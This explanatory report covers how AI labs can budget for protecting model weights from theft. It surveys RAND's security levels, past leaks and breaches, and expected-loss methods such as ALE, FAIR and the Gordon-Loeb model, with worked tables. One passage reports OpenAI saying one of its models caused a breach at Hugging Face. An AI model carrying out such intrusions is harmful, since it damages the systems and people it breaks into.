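# How AI labs can set security budgets when attack probabilities are unknown

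## What AI labs protect and why attack probabilities are missing

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have to decide every year how much to spend on protecting those models from theft. Car insurers can estimate the risk of theft from decades of claims on millions of cars, but labs have only a handful of incidents to go on, most of them poor matches for the attack they fear, so they cannot look up how likely that attack is. Economists, engineers and decision theorists have developed several ways to choose a budget anyway, which rest on different assumptions and sometimes give different amounts.

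The lab is guarding a set of files that contain the model weights, the huge number of values that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. The weights hold the model's abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

The standard reference on the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. They cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids nearly all of the training cost. To run the model, the thief also needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of the calculations that use the weights), which it might be possible to infer from the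 weights.

A thief who steals a model's weights also escapes the lab's rules. Labs that sell access over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but they can't control a copy on someone else's machines this way. They also can't get the copy back or make it useless, as a company can with stolen passwords by issuing new ones. The thief can easily duplicate the weights, and the lab may not notice the theft because its own copy stays in place.

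The size of model weights gives defenders one advantage. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the policy think tank IAPS, notes that weights run to terabytes. An engineer can memorise an algorithm but not a model's weights, and moving that much data covertly is hard. All of this concerns only labs that keep their weights private, because guarding a lab's own copies serves no purpose once it has published the weights.

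### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. The classes account for headcount, expertise, infrastructure, money and time, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

| Attacker class | Who belongs to it | Matching level, with an example of its measures |
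|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random | SL1: standard commercial protections, such as multifactor login |
| 2. Professional opportunists | Individual professionals, and capable groups making a low-priority effort | SL2: industry best practice throughout, with weights on servers only |
| 3. Criminal syndicates and insiders | Major hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: few people with access, through software that makes copying hard |
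| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run over 100 times a year | SL4: isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that those states put first | SL5: a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security |

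The classes differ widely in resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition that limits the second class to roughly one broadly skilled person with several weeks and $10,000. For the third, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes about ten people and $1 million, loosely following RAND. Each class has all the capacities of those below it, and each security level includes all the measures of those below it. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being.

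The definitions of the levels are hedged. An SL2 system "can likely thwart" most attacks of the second class, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that "likely" could have been a number. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks of the fifth class. The scale also matches defences to attackers without estimating whether a given attacker will attack, which is a bigger problem for anyone setting a budget.

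### The record of leaks and thefts

By 2024, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, according to RAND. It cites press reports on Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had been sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, and Mistral traced its leak to a customer's employee. Both look like cases of people passing on files they had legitimate access to, so they are weak evidence about break-ins.

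The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented case of outright theft as of December 2025.

The nearest thing to one since then happened at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and it began warning customers the next day. Its first notice reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On 9 November the company revised that account, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 describes the last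 item as incomplete model weights. Intruders had also broken in again on 24 October, through a cloud provider, and reached Fireworks' development machines.

Investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks placed both breaches in a wave of "LLMjacking", a crime in which hackers hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. The hackers were therefore probably not after weights, and the models involved were customers' unfinished ones, not a leading lab's flagship. A strict count of frontier-model thefts could reasonably leave this case out. The timing is more important, though. Fireworks knew it had an intruder and was investigating, yet it still took about a month to tell customers that the breach had touched models.

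### Why a short record settles little

A rough calculation shows how little a clean record can prove. Suppose, for illustration, that ten labs have guarded valuable weights for three years, or 30 lab-years in total, and that no theft has come to light. If every lab faces the same yearly chance of theft *p*, and thefts are independent, the chance of 30 clean lab-years is (1 − *p*)^30. This stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 9.5%, so at the usual 5% threshold the record cannot rule out a yearly chance of nearly one in ten for each lab.

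That upper limit assumes that every theft becomes public. If only half do, the limit doubles to about 19%. If one in five does, it rises to about 48%, and the public record barely constrains the estimate.

For the strongest attackers, one in five may be too high. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most advanced intrusions also last for years before anyone discovers them. Companies also choose to keep some incidents private. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no duty to report a breach. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant one in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government.

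The calculation's second weakness is its assumption that the chance of theft stays the same from year to year. More capable models are more attractive to steal, so past interest in weaker models may understate future interest. Bengio and colleagues also report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI said that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described the incident as a sign that models are getting better at complex, multistep cyber operations, particularly without the safeguards that normally restrict them. Someone who has stolen a model's weights is well placed to remove those safeguards. OpenAI argued that the same abilities help security teams find and fix weaknesses first. Attackers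 may therefore not gain on balance, but either way theft rates from 2023 are a poor guide to those in 2027.

### Attempts and successes

The chance that a given class of attacker steals the weights is the attempt probability multiplied by the success probability. The attempt probability is the chance that the class seriously tries to steal them within the year. The success probability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, given the attacker and the defences in place.

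A lab that knew its yearly chance of theft would still need to know how likely an attempt is and how likely an attempt is to succeed. For example, a hypothetical 1% chance of theft could describe a weakly defended lab that is rarely attacked (a 2% chance of an attempt and a 50% chance that it succeeds) or a well-defended lab that is often attacked (50% and 2%). A few years without a theft would look much the same at both labs. But if both cut security until an attempt has a 60% chance of success, the yearly chance of theft rises to 1.2% at the first lab and 30% at the second.

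A lab can use testing to learn how likely attacks are to succeed. Researchers from the security company Wiz spent about a year trying to break into three services that host AI models, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They got into all three and reached customers' private models and data, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). A lab can also ask experts to estimate the chance of success. RAND's announcement of the weights study gave the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, where an amateur might have less than a 20% chance and the most capable state more than 80%. Such estimates are least firm where the stakes are highest, because the experts agreed much less about the two strongest classes of attacker than about the three weaker ones.

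Hardly any of this helps estimate the probability of an attempt. A red team (a group that a company hires to attack its own systems) attacks on request, so its results don't show what a foreign intelligence service is planning. RAND's scores describe a single operation, and RAND warns that many attempts make an eventual success more likely. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 5% chance of succeeding, the probability of at least one success would be about 64%. The number of attempts depends on the attackers' priorities. Government agencies may know something about those, which is partly why IAPS recommends that governments and AI companies share intelligence on incidents and near misses. The number may also change with the defences, since attackers can respond to what they find.

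### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists call a situation *risk* when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and has a sound basis for their probabilities. For example, a company with thousands of employees can count the laptops it lost last year and predict next year's losses quite well.

*Knightian uncertainty* is uncertainty for which there is no sound basis for stating a probability. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who described it in 1921, and is also called ambiguity or deep uncertainty. For example, a lab can clearly describe the possibility that a state will make stealing the lab's newest model a top priority next year. But if one well-informed adviser puts the probability at 1% and another at 30%, neither has the data to show the other wrong.

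*Ignorance* goes further, because the decision-maker cannot even list the possibilities. A lab cannot estimate the probability of a method of attack that nobody on its staff has thought of. RAND catalogued 38 ways of attacking model weights and assumed that others exist which security experts do not yet know, because it found many cases of states using new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

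Most everyday security work deals with risk, where the probability of an attack can be estimated. Whether to pay for the step from SL3 to SL4 depends largely on how likely a state is to attack. That uncertainty is Knightian, meaning there is no reliable basis for estimating the probability.

### How organisations set budgets without probabilities

Organisations were setting security budgets long before anyone worried about model weights, mostly without good probabilities. Some adjust last year's figure, and some match the spending ratios of similar companies, such as security's share of IT spending. Many also use a compliance framework, which is a published list of security practices, and budget for those they have not yet adopted. One example is the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

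For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 security executives and managers in health care, finance, retail and government about how their organisations made these decisions. They wrote that a few years earlier, most firms had invested mainly according to industry best practice, without a detailed understanding of their own risk. In an article about the project, Moore and colleagues called the older style "gut and sore-thumb approaches" and asked how far firms had moved towards quantitative methods. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports that 81% of the interviewees thought that management supported their work and 88% said that their budgets had increased. It describes these results as conflicting with other research that found that firms underinvest. Both findings may be true,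 because a budget can grow every year and still be too small, and the interviewees had no better way than anyone else of knowing the right size.

Most of the interviewed firms relied on frameworks to make investment decisions, but *A Large-Scale Firm Level Cybersecurity Posture Dataset* (2024), citing the same interviews, observes that frameworks help a firm choose products and "do not help in setting an appropriate budget". The interviews are about a decade old and none of the four sectors is much like an AI lab, but a lab that turned to frameworks today would get even less help. According to IAPS, no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres. RAND says that its benchmarks are not a compliance regime and that its security levels do not by themselves imply which outcome a lab needs. A lab could therefore use SL3 as a checklist of what to buy, but would still not know whether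 SL3 was enough.

Peer spending ratios are no better a guide for a lab. A bank can compare itself with hundreds of other banks that have suffered thousands of attacks between them, so their average reflects some experience. Only a few labs hold frontier models, and none of them knows the probability of an attack, so their average would only combine guesses. It would also pass on any bias the labs share, such as the underinvestment that IAPS expects from private firms because they do not bear all the harm a breach does to society. Figures from outside the industry are even less useful. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* cites an estimate of around $200,000 a year for a typical firm's security spending, which is hard to apply to an asset that cost hundreds of times as much to make. Last year's budget is also a poor starting point, because the lab is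 now protecting a different model.

Companies also often invest in security after a breach. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues) uses this to explain why heavier security spending often goes together with more attacks in company data. A retailer can learn from a breach despite the losses, but if a lab waits for its first theft to improve security, its next model will be better protected while the thief still has the stolen one.

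## Laying out the options, the attackers and the losses

A lab can set out its budget options in a table before it chooses a rule for making the decision. Each row is a security package the lab could buy, and each column is something attackers might do in the coming year, including nothing. Each cell gives the total cost of that package in that situation, which is the price of the package plus the remaining expected loss from theft. To fill in the cells, the lab needs the price of each package, the probability that each attack would succeed against it if tried, and an estimate of the damage a theft would do, but it doesn't need to know how likely attackers are to try.

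*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) sets out a similar grid for a fictional appliance maker. The company sorts its databases by what a breach would cost, from $20 million to $100 million, and by the probability of a breach, from 20% to 80%. It multiplies the cost by the probability, so a $60 million database with a 40% chance of a breach has an expected loss of $24 million. The 40% combines the attempt probability with the success probability. An AI lab would do better to keep those two probabilities separate and give each attacker its own column.

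### What a security package costs

The cost of a package is everything the lab gives up by adopting it instead of carrying on as before. This includes equipment and software, but staff time and delays can cost an AI lab far more.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed several such costs in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a company-wide push that began in early April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and took some researchers off model training. Its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. By then Anthropic had cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

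Anthropic put no price on this, so the figures here are rough estimates. If the 150 engineers were away for three months, the company gave up 37.5 engineer-years, or about $38 million at an assumed $1 million a year each for pay and overheads. The engineers' usual work was presumably worth more to Anthropic than their pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the company's stock-market filing, gives a headcount of about 5,300 and yearly revenue of over $6.6 million per employee. At that rate, the same engineer-years come to about $250 million, which is probably too high because existing products keep bringing in revenue while engineers work on something else. Neither estimate includes the researchers' time.

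Delays to training can cause larger losses still. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training (the first main stage of training) of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The loss could grow, since Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

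A lab that delays a model keeps selling its existing ones, so it loses the extra revenue the new model would have brought in during the delay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. If a new model would have raised that by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million, and if by half, about $3.9 billion. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a one-day move can have many causes. A lab also loses less of its lead if its competitors are waiting too. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its own next flagship model.

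Only part of the cost of such a delay belongs in a budget for protecting weights. Anthropic wanted the six weeks partly to protect its weights and partly to improve alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). In its October filing, the company had given a narrower reason for a pre-training delay of more than a month, which may be the same delay. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the purpose was to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic has also postponed some model launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. The cost of those postponements belongs in a different budget, because Anthropic would have had to bear it even if nobody ever tried to steal a model.

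The same reasoning applies to benefits. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many of those fixes presumably protect customer data as well as weights. If a lab charges the whole cost of such work to weight security but counts only the weight thefts prevented, it will underestimate the work's value for money.

Facilities built to SL5, RAND's highest security level, are at the top of the range. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, writes in an essay for the US think tank IFP that building them at full scale would take "tens of billions in funding". A lab can't use that figure as its yearly security budget. Nevo proposes that the government own the facilities and build them jointly with industry, so no single lab would pay for everything. The sum presumably also covers data centres that labs would need anyway, and only the extra cost of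 securing them counts as security spending. The buildings would also last for years, so a lab could spread its share of the cost. If that share were $40 billion, for example, spreading it evenly over ten years would come to $4 billion a year before interest and running costs.

### The worked example

Suppose a lab is choosing between four packages. Amounts are in millions of dollars for one year, and all figures are illustrative.

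- **Baseline** keeps the current defences and adds no spending.
- **Hardened** costs 100 and tightens access to the existing systems.
- **Restricted** costs 400 and moves the weights to separate clusters that few people can use.
- **Isolated** costs 4,000 and keeps the weights in purpose-built facilities with no connection to outside networks.

The spending figures include staff time and delays. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, Restricted would cost about 2% of a year's computing bill and Isolated about 22%. Executives interviewed for *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) put their firms' security spending at 3% to 12% of the IT budget.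 Isolated would be a very large expense by ordinary corporate standards, though a computing bill is not quite the same as an IT budget.

The lab considers three attackers: a criminal group, a state service carrying out a standard operation, and a state that makes the theft a top priority. They correspond roughly to RAND's three strongest classes. The lab assumes at most one attempt a year and estimates the following success probabilities.

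| Package | Spending | Criminal group | State service | Top-priority operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Hardened | 100 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Restricted | 400 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Isolated | 4,000 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

A real lab might want more columns. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing mentions people who seek jobs under a false identity to reach proprietary information, and employees who share sensitive data under pressure. Someone with legitimate access might get past defences that would stop a more skilled outsider.

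The lab also needs to estimate what a theft would cost it, and here it uses 10,000, or $10 billion. That is more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. The cost of training is a poor guide to this figure, because the lab still has its own copy of the model. *Investing in Cybersecurity* counts the cost of detecting and correcting the breach, revenue lost to a damaged reputation, and successful lawsuits. For model weights, the largest item may be the lost lead over competitors. The estimate has to include harm in later years, even though the spending covers only one year, because a thief can use the model long after the theft.

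The lab can now fill in the table. If it buys Hardened and a state service attacks, it spends 100 and has a 0.60 chance of losing 10,000, so the expected total cost is 100 + 0.60 × 10,000 = 6,100. It calculates the other cells the same way.

| Package | No attack | Criminal group | State service | Top-priority operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Hardened | 100 | 1,100 | 6,100 | 9,600 |
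| Restricted | 400 | 600 | 2,400 | 8,400 |
| Isolated | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 7,000 |

If one package cost more than another in every column of the table, the lab could rule it out without knowing anything about attempt probabilities. The lab can't rule out any of these packages that way, because cheaper packages do better if nobody attacks and more expensive ones do better against a top-priority operation.

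Baseline has the lowest total cost if there is no attack, Restricted if a criminal group or a state service attacks, and Isolated if a state makes the theft a top priority. Hardened is never the cheapest, but it could be a sensible choice for a lab that expects either no attack or a criminal one. It costs 300 less than Restricted if there is no attack and 500 more if criminals attack.

Each entry is an average over whether the attack succeeds or fails. If the lab buys Restricted and a state service attacks, the entry is 2,400, but the lab has a four-in-five chance of paying only the 400 for security and a one-in-five chance of a total cost of 10,400. A lab that could not survive a loss of 10,000 should list the attack's success and failure as separate outcomes.

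The averages are also only as accurate as the lab's estimates of the success probabilities, which tests can refine. According to Deutscher, Amodei has suggested that outside auditors use simulated cyberattacks to check how well labs protect their weights.

### Whose loss counts

The 10,000 covers only the private loss, the part of the harm that falls on the lab. The external loss falls on everyone else. For example, criminals might use a stolen model to attack hospitals, or a hostile state might use one to speed up its weapons research. *Investing in Cybersecurity* defines the social cost of a breach as the sum of the two:

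social loss = private loss + external loss

Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou argue that firms tend to spend too little on security, partly because they ignore the external loss. A profit-seeking firm adds security until the last dollar it spends reduces its own expected loss by just one dollar. If that dollar also reduces other people's expected losses, society gains more than a dollar from it and would gain from further spending, but the firm has no financial reason to continue.

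Gordon and colleagues interviewed senior executives and found support for the premise: firms gave little, if any, consideration to external losses when deciding on security investments. They also studied major breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, and concluded that such breaches often reduce a firm's earnings for that year significantly but usually have no significant long-term financial effect. A firm can therefore recover from a breach that does lasting harm to others. However, four cases are a small sample, and a lab whose best model is stolen may not recover as easily as a retailer that loses card numbers.

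A second version of the example sets the loss at 100,000 to include external harm. This figure is also illustrative and assumes that nine-tenths of the harm falls outside the lab. The spending and the success probabilities stay the same.

| Package | No attack | Criminal group | State service | Top-priority operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Hardened | 100 | 10,100 | 60,100 | 95,100 |
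| Restricted | 400 | 2,400 | 20,400 | 80,400 |
| Isolated | 4,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 34,000 |

Suppose the lab knew that a state service would attack this year. Moving from Restricted to Isolated would cost another 3,600 and cut the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. This would reduce the lab's own expected loss by only 1,500, so the lab would stay with Restricted. But it would reduce everyone's combined expected loss by 15,000, which is well worth the money. The lab and the public would therefore want different packages even if they agreed on every probability.

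A lab's own losses from a breach are hard to estimate, and the losses to others are harder. In a survey by Gordon and colleagues, firms of every kind had trouble putting a dollar value on future losses from breaches, and finance chiefs were less optimistic about doing so than the executives in charge of IT or security. After a breach, a lab can check its own losses against its accounts, but people harmed by a stolen model may never learn where it came from.

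The law can turn some external loss into private loss by making the lab pay for harm to others. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) examines legal cases to assess how far this happens with security breaches. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that people could sue it over harm its models cause. It is less clear that a court would hold a lab responsible for what a thief did with a stolen copy of a model. If a court would, the lab should count the expected damages as private loss, which would narrow the gap between the two tables.

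The case for more spending also weakens if attackers can switch targets, a possibility that Farrow and Szanton include in their models. Suppose two labs have equally capable models and one improves its defences. A thief who wants any frontier model may steal the other lab's instead, and the public suffers about the same harm. The first lab has protected itself but done little for anyone else, so the 15,000 in the example would be far too high. If both labs kept trying to be the harder target, they could together spend too much. This matters less when the thief wants one particular model, or when one lab is clearly ahead.

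### Competition between labs

Even a lab that wanted to prevent external harm might limit its security spending for fear of falling behind its rivals. Nevo argues that heavy security spending puts a company at a competitive disadvantage if other market leaders don't do the same. In the example, this would raise the spending figure for any package that involves a delay, because losing six weeks costs more when competitors keep training.

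Amodei agrees that competition pushes standards down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he argues that it can also push them up. He writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in adopting it. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. As chief executive, he has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's recent six-week delay is some evidence for it. After reading the October filing, thezvi had concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, beyond letting outside evaluators in. About a month later, Anthropic announced the delay without waiting for an industry-wide agreement.

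Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough, however. He wants legislation to stop companies training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. If such a law bound every serious competitor, a lab that chose a more secure package would lose less of its lead by delaying training to protect its weights.

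## Using expected-loss formulas and seeing where they break

A lab could use its table to choose a package by assigning a probability to each column, averaging across each row and picking the lowest expected total cost. Security managers have used versions of this calculation for about fifty years, and it works well for risks with a long record. For the theft of model weights, the answer depends mostly on the attempt probabilities, the numbers the lab knows least about.

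### Annualised loss expectancy

The simplest version is annualised loss expectancy, or ALE. Boise State University's *Module 1*, a teaching text on security, defines it as follows:

ALE = incidents per year × loss per incident

The US National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for ADP Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) applied the method to government computer centres (ADP stands for automatic data processing). One example is a centre that loses money whenever a power cut delays its work.

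| Length of power cut | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.75 | $3,000 | $2,250 |
| Four hours | 0.31 | $21,000 | $6,510 |
| Eight hours | 0.10 | $67,000 | $6,700 |
| One day | 0.09 | $260,000 | $23,400 |
| Total | | | $38,860 |

The one-day cut is the least likely but accounts for 60% of the total, so a mistake about it distorts the estimate most. This is manageable for power cuts because the building engineer and the local electricity company can say how often they happen.

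For deliberate acts, however, the bureau wrote that there was no easy way to estimate the probability. In its fraud example, it first put the expected yearly loss from tampering with one payment program at $100,000, then suggested that repeated analysis might bring the figure down to $10,000, a change based on judgement alone.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), which adapted a procedure by Robert Courtney of IBM, advised that estimates within a factor of ten were good enough in most cases. It offered a scale of frequencies from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. Tenfold errors are less of a problem when an agency is ranking hundreds of risks, from mislabelled tapes to floods, than when it is deciding how much to spend on one.

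The 1979 guideline also told analysts to use common sense about events that had never happened. In its example, between 100 and 1,000 people know that someone could divert cheques from a payment system by changing an address. Fraud then probably happens more often than once in 30 years but less often than once in ten days. The number of people who know, and how far management tolerates dishonesty, help the analyst choose between once in three years and once in 100 days. An AI lab can reason this way about its own staff, but not about a foreign intelligence service, where a few officials whose priorities are secret decide whether to attack.

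### FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a modern descendant of ALE that divides the two inputs into smaller parts. The Open Group, an industry standards body, based its version on work by Jack Jones and Alex Hutton. In the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), risk depends on how often losses occur and how large they are. Loss frequency depends on how often attackers act and how susceptible the target is. An analyst estimates how often attackers act from how often they come into contact with the target and how likely they are then to act, and estimates susceptibility from the attackers' capability and the strength of the defences. A lab that estimates attempt and success probabilities separately is already doing something similar.

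FAIR analysts enter ranges instead of single numbers, and a computer draws random values from those ranges many times. The FAIR Institute considers this technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, integral to the method, according to TechTarget's *Using the FAIR model to quantify cyber-risk*. The analyst can report the average loss, the most likely loss or the chance that losses exceed a given amount, as The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) explains. The last is especially useful to a lab because an average can hide a small chance of disaster.

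However, an analyst who has only a range still needs a probability. Suppose a lab's advisers agree only that the chance of an attempt by a state service is between 1% and 30%. Treating every value in that range as equally likely gives an average of 15.5% and, with the Baseline package, an expected loss from this attacker of about 1,400. Treating 1% to 3% as being as likely as 10% to 30%, a common way of handling quantities known only roughly, gives an average of about 8.5% and an expected loss of about 770. Nobody has any data on which weighting is right, so the choice is another guess, which readers of the final report are less likely to notice.

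### The Gordon-Loeb model

ALE and FAIR estimate a risk. To get from there to a budget, a lab also needs to know how much risk each extra million removes. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the standard model of that decision. It uses these quantities:

- *t* is the attempt probability.
- *v* is the success probability with no new spending.
- *λ* is the loss if the attack succeeds.
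- *z* is the amount of new spending.
- *S*(*z*) is the success probability after that spending, which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability function.

Without new spending, the expected loss is *vtλ*. With it, the firm's total cost is

*z* + *S*(*z*) × *tλ*

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about *S*. A target that is already invulnerable stays so, spending nothing leaves the success probability at *v*, and each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. Total cost is then lowest where the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

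−*S*′(*z*) × *tλ* = 1

This is the first-order condition, and *S*′(*z*) is the slope of the breach function.

To get an actual budget, the lab has to choose a breach function. One of the two families that Gordon and Loeb study is *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β*, where *α* and *β* describe how well spending works. With *α* = 0.01 and *β* = 1, and amounts in millions of dollars as before, it becomes

*S*(*z*) = *v*/(0.01*z* + 1)

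If *v* is 0.9, as it is for a state service attacking Baseline, spending of 100, 400 and 4,000 lowers the success probability to 0.45, 0.18 and 0.02. The packages at those prices have 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05, so the curve is a little optimistic but broadly similar. With a loss of 10,000, the first-order condition gives

*z* = 100 × (√(90*t*) − 1)

or zero where that would be negative.

Gordon and Loeb also proved that for both of their families, optimal spending is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This result is often quoted as the 37% rule. The table shows the optimum and the cap for three attempt probabilities.

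| Attempt probability | Expected loss without spending | Optimal spending | 37% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 0 | 33 |
| 5% | 450 | 112 | 166 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 571 | 1,655 |

If the probability of an attempted attack is 1%, the first $1 million of spending would reduce the expected loss by only $0.9 million, so the lab should spend nothing. If the probability is 50%, it should spend $571 million. The spending cap also rises fiftyfold, from $33 million to $1.7 billion, because it is a fixed share of the expected loss, which is proportional to the attempt probability. A lab that doesn't know which probability is right therefore doesn't know which cap applies.

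The optimal budget can also be far below the 37% cap. When *β* is 1, it never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. It almost reaches that limit at a 5% attempt probability, but at a 50% probability it is only 13% of the expected loss, so a lab that spent 37% would spend nearly three times too much.

The choice of breach function adds further doubt. In Gordon and Loeb's other family, *S*(*z*) = *v*^(*αz* + 1), and highly vulnerable targets are very expensive to improve. In one of their examples, a firm should protect information only if its vulnerability is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range it is safe enough already, and above it each dollar achieves too little. With *α* still at 0.01, the lab's optimal budget under this function is zero at an attempt probability of 5% and about 1,477 at 50%, compared with 112 and 571 under the earlier function. Spending is much less effective here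 at the same *α*, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but they show how strongly the budget depends on the choice of function.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* shows the same dependence in its example of an appliance maker. The company never spends more than $4 million on a database, even one worth $100 million with a 60% chance of a breach, because the example assumes that the first $1 million cuts that chance to 15%. A lab can partly guard against choosing a bad curve by testing its defences at different levels of spending, but it has no such test for *t*.

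### Where the 37% comes from and when it fails

The cap holds if each extra million spent on security cuts an attack's remaining probability of success by the same percentage as the million before it, or by a smaller one. Mathematicians call a function that relates spending to probability in this way log-convex, and both of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions are log-convex.

Let *z* now be the optimal budget and *r* the proportional rate at which the last million reduces the success probability. Earlier millions worked at least as well, so the success probability has fallen from *v* to *ve*^(−*rz*) or less. The first-order condition also requires the last million to save exactly a million, so *r* × *S*(*z*) × *tλ* = 1. Putting the two together gives

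*z*/(*vtλ*) ≤ *rz* × *e*^(−*rz*)

The left side is spending as a share of the expected loss. The right side has the form *y* × *e*^(−*y*), which peaks at 1/*e* when *y* is 1.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the cap held for every breach function that met their assumptions. The mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended it to a wide range of functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, but it does not hold for all of them. In 2006, Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found a counterexample in which a budget of *b* makes the target completely secure:

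*S*(*z*) = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* for spending below *b*, and zero above it

As spending approaches *b*, each million removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk, so it becomes worthwhile to keep spending. With *k* just above 2, optimal spending can come close to 50% of the expected loss. Willemson then adjusted the end of the curve to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, and optimal spending could still come close to 50%. When he dropped a technical smoothness requirement, he could bring *k* close to 1 and optimal spending close to 100%.

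Kjell Hausken found counterexamples slightly earlier by departing further from the model. According to Willemson, one of them replaces steadily diminishing returns with a logistic curve, on which early spending achieves little and later spending achieves more. Parts of weight security may well behave this way. If a capable attacker can get the weights out by any of ten routes, a lab that closes nine may barely hinder the attacker, and most of the security benefit comes from the money spent on closing the tenth.

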